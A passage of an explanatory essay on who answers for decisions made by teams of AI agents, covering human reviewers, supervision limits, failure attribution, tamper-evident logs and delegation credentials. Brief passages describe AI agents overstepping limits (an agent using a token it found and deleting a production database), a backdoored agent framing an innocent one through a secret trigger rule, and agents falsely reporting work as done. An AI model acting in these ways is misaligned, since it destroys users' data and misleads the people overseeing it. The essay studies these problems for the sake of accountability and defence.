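Vasquez is only partly a moral crumple zone. Unlike the Patriot crews, she had the information she needed in front of her, and her job was to look at it. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly when it lasts for hours, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed.

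### Explaining decisions that a machine made

Most people who work with AI will never be involved in a fatal accident, but many have to defend its decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers for about an hour and a half each. They found AI in three roles:

| Role of the AI | Example | Who decides | What the worker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Software that flags possible problems on a scan | The doctor | Check the suggestion and answer for the diagnosis |
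| Arbiter | A system that approves or rejects loans | The AI | Explain the result to the customer |
| Manager | A system that assigns shifts or recommends job candidates | The AI, by default | Follow it or justify doing otherwise |

The bank workers were in the most uncomfortable position. One said of rejected customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had two customers in very similar situations, one approved and one rejected, and could only apologize. Some knew of bankruptcies that had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster. They thought the system had not taken these causes into account, but they had little means of entering that information.

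In the third role, people could often disagree with the AI, but disagreeing took more effort than agreeing. A recruiting director said that people had to explain to the team why they rejected its recommendation, but not why they accepted it. The insurer's reviewer probably faces the same imbalance. Approving a refusal takes one click, whereas rejecting it may mean telling a manager why the backlog is still there.

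Lee and colleagues call the mismatch an accountability-authority asymmetry. Their sample is small, and they studied each AI role mostly in one industry, so the differences could be due to banking or medicine rather than the AI's role. They did not interview the people who designed the systems or decided to adopt them, or the customers and patients affected. The systems produced scores, decisions and schedules, so the study provides little evidence about agents that carry out long tasks.

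In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) spent years observing and interviewing people in this position at a German bank, a plant seed developer and a consumer goods firm. In each, an AI tool had taken over a decision that experts used to make. The experts could not easily overrule the tool but still had to present its results.

The bank's loan consultants hid the tool's reasons from customers and gave their own instead. One found it "quite convenient" to blame inflation and a new income threshold, since no customer could check. Another insisted that a puzzled customer must have an unknown bad entry in his credit history. Most customers applied only once in several years and tended to go to another bank rather than argue, so the consultants seldom found out that their explanations were unconvincing.

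The seed company's sorters also made up reasons at first, such as the colour of the seeds. But they dealt with the same supply managers every week, and these managers complained that "colour" did not tell them which country to send a batch to. The sorters began studying the machine's images and comparing them with how the seeds grew, and eventually they could explain much of what the machine was doing. The recruiters at the consumer goods firm presented the tool's scores as objective facts until senior managers asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months with the developers on a report that compared each candidate with existing staff.

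Having to answer therefore made some people learn more, as long as someone kept asking. It did not restore the sorters' control over the decision, because the machine sorted each seed as soon as it had assessed it. At the bank, it produced explanations that were worse than none. If the insurer's reviewer told the customer that the pipes had been badly maintained, the customer might pay a plumber for a report while the misread date remained uncorrected.

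All three tools that Mayer and colleagues studied made predictions from data. They warn that their findings might not hold for generative AI, since customers could ask it to explain a decision themselves. Their study was about how experts keep the trust of the people they advise, and it did not test whether anyone's explanation led to better decisions.

### How many machines one person can supervise

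Robotics researchers have a simple formula for this, known as fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it ready to work alone again. Then:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it works, its supervisor has time to deal with five others, so one person can supervise six agents (10 ÷ 2 + 1).

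With six agents, however, the supervisor is busy every minute of the day, and no two agents can need help at once. If they need help at random times, some will have to wait. A standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly three minutes, assuming that the time each agent works alone and the time it needs from the supervisor are both random, with the same averages as before. The supervisor also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes a minute each time, interaction time rises to three minutes and fan-out falls to about four.

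Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested such delays in a simulation of one person controlling several drones. They reported in 2008 that including the delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not realising that a drone needed their attention.

Better AI agents can work alone for longer, but this may not let one person supervise more of them, because each agent then produces more work to check. With an hour of neglect time and 2 minutes of interaction, the formula gives a fan-out of 31. If checking the hour's work brings the interaction to 10 minutes, fan-out drops to seven.

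In the formula, neglect also lowers performance gradually, and the supervisor can correct the loss afterwards. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds. Even a person watching only that agent might not have stopped it in time, so for actions like this, whether the agent has to ask first matters more than how many agents the person is watching.

### What people do when agents ask for approval

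Having an AI agent ask permission before it acts gives people control only if they read the requests. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the actions it asked permission for. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. But if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time. A useful measurement would have to count how many dangerous requests people refuse.

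Anthropic also found that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. We can't tell from these figures whether they were supervising better or were just more confident.

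Some of the neglect is deliberate. Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants on what they call AI complacency, in which employees knowingly skip checking an AI's output even when the AI makes systematic errors. They attribute it to a lack of accountability for monitoring. This supports naming someone, as long as that person answers for checking the output and not just for the result.

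But making someone accountable doesn't give them more time. Most adults read about four words a second, so the insurer's reviewer could read about 16 words in four seconds. That was enough for the orchestrator's one-line reason and nothing else, however conscientious the reviewer was.

It also cannot preserve knowledge. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied cancer specialists who used AI for a year and found that early performance gains hid what they call "intuition rust", a gradual dulling of expert judgement. An organisation might therefore appoint a qualified overseer who, a year or two later, can no longer tell when the AI is wrong. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators partly for this reason. A claims reviewer could similarly decide some files each week before seeing the agents' recommendations.

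### Answering for the decision to use the system

People who favour a named person can accept nearly all of this and reply that organisations are just naming the wrong one. Someone decided to put the system into use, and decided how many people would watch it and what it could do without permission. They had weeks rather than seconds to decide, and they could have decided otherwise. On this view, Uber should have named whoever could have kept a second person in the car, and Skyguide whoever could have required two controllers at night. The Swiss court's verdict followed similar reasoning.

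The reply is less convincing for the Tornado. The American military operated the Patriots and the British maintained the aircraft, while others had written the computer's definition of a missile and planned the routes. An American general in Qatar had overall command of the war, but he could hardly have been expected to know about the codes at one battery. As in the Black Hawk shootdown, the only person with authority over everyone involved was too far away to see how their work fitted together.

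So the reply works only if the senior person really controls the system. That seems to require at least four things:

- **Power to stop:** the person can pause or restrict the system without first winning an argument with someone else.
- **Information:** the person learns how often it goes wrong from a source other than the system itself.
- **Time:** the person can study that information and act before much more harm is done.
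- **Resources:** the person can pay for staff, testing or changes, or can refuse to run the system without them.

Applied to the refused claim, they give very different results for the two people involved:

| Condition | The reviewer | The head of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Can reject one refusal, but not stop the queue | Can probably stop the whole system |
| Information | Can open the form, but is shown only a one-line reason | Sees the backlog shrink, but perhaps not how many refusals are wrong |
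| Time | Four seconds a file | Days or weeks |
| Resources | None | A budget for reviewers and changes, if the board agrees |

The reviewer meets none of the conditions fully, so it would be unfair to make them answer for how the queue performs. It would be fairer to hold a reviewer responsible if they had five minutes for a file and still did not open it. If 300 refusals arrived every day, four people would each need about six hours to read them at that pace.

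The head of claims meets most of the conditions but lacks information, which would take fairly little time to get. Suppose the insurer picks 100 refusals at random each week and has someone read the original forms without seeing the agents' reasons. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours. If 3% of all refusals are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong refusal. The head of claims would then know within a week or so that something was wrong, without reading 300 files a day.

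A head of claims who never asked for such a check could not fairly plead ignorance. Courts and regulators already ask what commanders and senior managers should have known, and the same question applies here. But if the head of claims had asked for the check and the board had refused to pay for it, the board should have to answer for that decision.

Even a well-informed head of claims could not retrain the document agent, which another company built. But the insurer could stop using the agent, or have a person confirm every date that could be read in two ways, and the head of claims could fairly answer for whether the insurer did either.

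## Tracing failures and containing errors in teams of AI agents

The head of claims could stop using the document agent only after somebody discovered that it had caused the wrongful refusal. Computer scientists use the term "failure attribution" for finding which agent, and which step, caused a multi-agent system to fail, which depends on good records. It would be better to catch the misread date before the letter went out, and many designers rely on an orchestrator to catch such errors. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly since 2025.

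### Two ways to define the decisive step

Much of this research uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. Experts marked the decisive error in each run, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this rule as a formula. The outcome *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and the decisive error is the earliest step *t* in a failed run whose correction would have made *Z* equal 0.

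Usually nobody knows for certain what would have happened. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the labels in Who&When come from experts' judgement, not from running the system again.

For a newer collection called TraceElephant, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*). Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a later agent with the explicit job of catching invented facts misses it. The run could still have succeeded until that miss, so TraceElephant's rule attributes the failure to the later agent, while Who&When's rule would attribute it to the agent that invented the fact.

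The two rules can give different answers for the refused claim:

| Version of the claims system | Who&When's rule | TraceElephant's rule |
|---|---|---|
| As described, counting only the AI agents | Document agent | Document agent |
| As described, counting the human reviewer too | Document agent | Reviewer |
| With an extra agent that must check dates against the forms, counting only the AI agents | Document agent | The extra agent |

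In the first row, the rules give the same result because no AI agent had the job of checking dates. The fraud agent was looking for dishonesty and never opened the form.

TraceElephant's rule makes sense for software, because a developer wants to know which part to repair. Using it to judge people would be unfair, because it depends on whose job it was to check, not on whether they had time. A reviewer who had four seconds per file would still be found at fault. Under either rule, neither the head of claims nor the person who built the queue could be found at fault, because they took no step in the run.

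### How often tools find the right step

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems that answered questions, searched the web or fixed software. A fifth of the runs came from a system with only one agent, and the researchers treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. They had AI tools read the records and name the agent and the step at fault. Full records included each agent's inputs and outputs and details of how it was set up.

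| What the tool could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full records, the correct answer to the task, and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full records and the correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records only | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| The correct answer and the agents' outputs, without inputs or metadata | about 54% | about 17% |

The refused claim shows why tracing an error can require an agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The document agent's output was "6 May", which looks normal. Only someone who can also see the form will notice that the customer wrote 05/06. Who&When records only outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs a developer could not reliably find the cause. When agents come from several companies, each company may hold only its own part of the record, so an investigator could easily see an agent's output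 without its input.

Even when given full records and the correct answer, the tool named the wrong agent about 34% of the time. If the insurer used it to trace wrongful refusals, it might demand money from the wrong supplier. The tool is accurate enough to decide where to look first, but not to decide who pays. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

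Better methods have also helped. In the original Who&When study, language models judged the records directly. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best of these methods found the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) reports results for 1,228 failed runs, including all of Who&When. Its method first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used that information properly, so that it can distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Quincy and Honolulu. Finally, the method rereads the whole record with these findings and picks a step, which need not be one it had flagged.

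| Runs | Origin of the errors | BLADE: right agent | BLADE: right step | Right step from simply reading the whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
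| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |
| Average of the five | | 66.8% | 57.6% | 52.0% |

BLADE did not have the correct answers to the tasks, and analysing all the runs cost about $1.90. But researchers had planted the errors in 1,044 of the 1,228 runs, about 85%. The hand-crafted teams in Who&When also used Magentic-One, and there BLADE found the right step in only 31.0% of runs, compared with 80.9% when the errors were planted. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a planted error is probably easier to find, and nobody can dispute where it is. The insurer's own failures would not be planted, so the lower figures are the better guide.

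### When several answers are right

These scores count only one explanation of each failure as correct. Chen and colleagues first had experts label the runs independently and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so the experts disagreed about the step 36% as much as they would have by chance. The experts then discussed the uncertain cases and settled on one answer for each, so a tool that agreed with an outvoted expert would be marked wrong.

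*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that several answers to which step caused a failure can be equally valid, because experts have different ideas of how a team should have approached the task. One might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept their starting with code. Three experts labelled 289 runs, marking as many steps as they liked and explaining what the agent should have done instead at each one. They differed on which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The researchers keep all the answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them.

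They found that language models, when asked several times, gave many of the same explanations as the experts. They conclude that models had seemed bad at this task mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer. That is probably part of the reason, but a test that accepts more answers is also easier to pass.

In the refused claim, one engineer might say the document agent should have queried the ambiguous date. Another might think 6 May was a reasonable guess, but that the fraud agent should have opened the form before raising a suspicion. A third might blame the orchestrator for giving the reviewer a one-line reason without the original date. Any of these changes could have prevented the refusal. The insurer can make all three, but a court would find it harder to decide which supplier has to pay.

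### Records that can survive a dispute

Developers keep most logs to find bugs. Du and Chen point out that such a log may not prove which agent made each entry, the order of the entries, or that none were deleted. When money is at stake, a supplier has a reason to dispute or alter the log.

Du and Chen therefore propose a system called Audita, whose records are harder to challenge. Each agent signs its messages with a secret key, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and declares what effect it intends. At regular intervals, a separate recorder computes a short code from all the messages so far and publishes it. If anyone later changes or deletes a message, the records will no longer produce the same code. The supplier, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can each check the records against the published code themselves.

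Audita then applies the law of negligence, asking whether the agent had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. An agent can breach a duty without changing the outcome. For example, if the fraud agent forgot to file a required daily report, it breached a duty, but the customer would have received the same letter anyway.

On the third question, Audita gives each agent a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. An agent gets 1 if changing its action alone would have prevented the harm, and 1/2 if one other action would also have had to change. When the two factories each dump 20 kg of pollutant, Jiang and Naumov find nobody responsible, but Audita would give each factory 1/2. If each dumped 10 kg, both would get 1. The degrees do not have to add up to one, so Audita avoids the problem that a fixed total caused in *The Accountability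 Horizon*.

Even valid signatures do not establish who was at fault. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that follows a secret rule. If a particular innocent agent sends its usual message, the malicious agent issues a harmful command and cites that message as the reason. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The harm would not have happened without the innocent agent's message, and every signature is genuine, so the record correctly shows the innocent agent as a cause. Audita therefore counts an agent as culpable only if it also breached a duty registered in advance.

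This protects innocent agents, but the result then depends on whoever wrote the list of duties. If the insurer never registered a duty to query ambiguous dates, the document agent might be identified as a cause of the refusal but not as culpable, and the missing duty would be the insurer's own omission.

Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals a key and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it. If an agent found and used another agent's signing key in the same way, the record would show the wrong author. An exact analysis also requires investigators to re-run the system unchanged, which is difficult if a supplier hosts the model and keeps updating it. Du and Chen present the result as a way to inform the judgment of people and courts, not replace it.

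### Who authorised the agent

Signed messages can show what an agent did. To show who allowed it to act, the agent needs a delegation credential, a digital document that another program can check.

Many services now use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on someone's account without knowing the password. The service issues a token that lists what the app may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, and that OAuth was not designed for agents that pass work to other agents. They propose treating delegation as a contract that the system checks every time the agent acts. A delegation could expire after ten seconds, apply only inside the company's network, or cover proposals but not budgets. Each agent has its own identity and does not pose as the user. An agent that delegates further must grant narrower powers than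 its own.

At the insurer, the head of claims might authorise the orchestrator to process household claims until five o'clock. The orchestrator could then allow the document agent to read certain forms for one hour. If the document agent tried to send a refusal letter, or to open a form the next day, the system would reject the request.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) makes a similar proposal for agents that deal with strangers. Its credential ties an agent to a human owner and can limit what the agent does, how much it spends and for how long. The credential also includes a fingerprint of the model and its usual behaviour, so others can detect whether the owner has secretly swapped the model. The aim is to make it impossible for owners to deny that an agent was acting for them.

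A credential like this might have saved the PocketOS database. If it had covered only the testing environment, Railway could have refused to delete a production volume. But Railway would have had to ask for the credential as well as the token.

For the refused claim, however, every credential would have been in order. The document agent had permission to read the form but misread it. The credentials would prove that someone using the head of claims' key had authorised the orchestrator and that the orchestrator had authorised the document agent, but not that the head of claims understood the risk, that the limits were sensible, or that anyone was at fault. The customer could argue that the head of claims authorised these agents and should answer for them. The head of claims could reply that the permission to read forms did not cover misreading them.

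A company also chooses whose name goes on the credential. If a junior employee has to click "allow" each morning, the chain will lead to that employee, however little say they had in the design. This would create a moral crumple zone, where the records support blaming someone who had little control over the system.

### Whether a coordinator makes teams more reliable

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising agents. The April 2026 version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, office work, programming and planning in Minecraft. Every structure had the same tools and instructions and a comparable computing budget.

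| Structure | How the agents work | Tasks completed | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Alone | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent team | Separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised team | They discuss the task with one another and try to agree | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralised team | An orchestrator divides the work and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |

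Kim and colleagues call the last column "trace-level error amplification". The figure of 17.2 for independent teams estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work resulted from failures of coordination. It does not mean that these teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. A separate factor compares how often teams and single agents failed at the task, and Kim and colleagues put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average completion rates in the table imply even smaller differences. Independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, while centralised and decentralised teams failed about as often as one.

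Having agents check one another's work seems to help, and an orchestrator is one way to organise the checking. Centralised teams wasted less work than decentralised ones but did not complete more tasks. The comparison with independent teams is a little unfair to them, because nobody even took a vote on their answers.

The averages combine very different results from different tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at the news. On the Minecraft tasks, centralised teams scored 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and finished in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, and used up its budget on messages. The insurer's work resembles both kinds of task,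 since different claims can go to different agents but the steps within one claim depend on each other.

Teams also tended to help less once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks alone. Today's leading models are well ahead of the best ones tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so adding agents to tasks like these may now help less.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found a bigger advantage for central planning. They gave teams of up to five agents 20 linked programming jobs, either with fixed assignments or leaving the agents to divide the work themselves. Teams with fixed assignments failed a median of 4 tests per run, compared with 19 for self-organising teams. Agents in self-organising teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's work, or started a job before the parts it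 needed were ready. These teams were also slower than those with fixed assignments, and the typical one took longer than a single agent.

Fixed assignments also had a disadvantage. If one agent was slow, no other agent could take over its job, so the others waited longer. Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with fixed assignments "centralised", but the researchers had assigned the jobs in advance, and no AI agent was in charge. The study is therefore good evidence for having a clear plan, but only indirect evidence for having an orchestrator. At the insurer, a person could provide the plan.

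### Responsibility without a central coordinator

A team might also get the benefits of supervision without a single supervisor. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) proposed that agents make explicit commitments to each other. When agent A gives a job to agent B and B accepts, B becomes responsible for doing it. A stays responsible for monitoring B, checking the result and finding a replacement if B fails. If B passes part of the job to C, B must supervise C in the same way but still owes A the result. As in military doctrine, and unlike in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, whoever delegates keeps their own responsibility.

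Nguyen and colleagues tested this on office tasks in which some of the tools failed. They divided the tools among the agents so that no agent could finish alone. With GPT-5.4, teams using commitments scored 72.8, compared with 66.5 for the best of ten other methods, some of them centralised. The score fell to 60.4 when the delegating agent had no explicit responsibility, and to 50.4 when the agent doing the job had none. The larger drop is perhaps unsurprising, but the smaller one suggests that agents work better if the one that hands over a job has to keep watching it.

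Nguyen and colleagues also gave each method a "responsibility" score, and their own method scored highest, at 82.8%. The score combines how often agents reported a failure, changed what they were doing, fixed the problem and completed the task. It measures diligence, but it doesn't show that anyone could demand an explanation from the agents or impose consequences on them. The researchers write that their mechanism "does not replace human accountability".

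### False reports that spread

These structures are all meant to contain honest mistakes, but agents can also mislead one another. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which interacting agents amplified misinformation and reported failed tasks as complete.

Even a strict orchestrator might not refuse false reports, because language models are often agreeable rather than honest, which may keep one agent from challenging another. Mieczkowski's self-organising teams and Kim's decentralised ones depend on agents sharing a lot, so a structure that helps agents catch mistakes could also help false reports spread.

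If agents copied such behaviour from one another, failures would also be harder to trace. Suppose one of the insurer's fraud agents starts to mark claims as investigated without looking at them, the orchestrator accepts this, and 50 other agents follow. For one refused claim, Who&When's rule would probably point to the agent that skipped that investigation. The rule covers only a single run, so it could miss both the agent that started the habit and the decision to let the agents see each other's work. Someone would have to compare many runs to find either.

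### An orchestrator is not an accountable person

A central coordinator can see what the other agents have done and correct or stop them. An accountable person has to answer for the result. An organisation can have either one without the other.

The insurer had an orchestrator when it refused the claim, yet nobody at the company could explain the refusal. A better orchestrator might have led to fewer wrongful refusals, but it would not have made this one easier to explain. A company could also run a team without an orchestrator, in which agents supervise one another through commitments, and still name a manager who answers for the team's actions. The delegation credentials would lead back to that manager even though no agent was in charge.

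An orchestrator can make the manager's job easier by providing one place to watch the work and stop it. But the orchestrator can also fail. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agents ignored a requirement that something be within a five-minute walk. It was unclear whether the orchestrator had left the requirement out or the agent searching the web had overlooked it. If the only record had been the orchestrator's summary, an investigator might never have learned that the requirement existed.

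The head of claims has a similar problem with the one-line reasons in the queue, so the insurer should store every agent's inputs and outputs where the orchestrator cannot change them. Whoever checks the weekly sample of refusals could then trace the date from the customer's form to the point where it changes.
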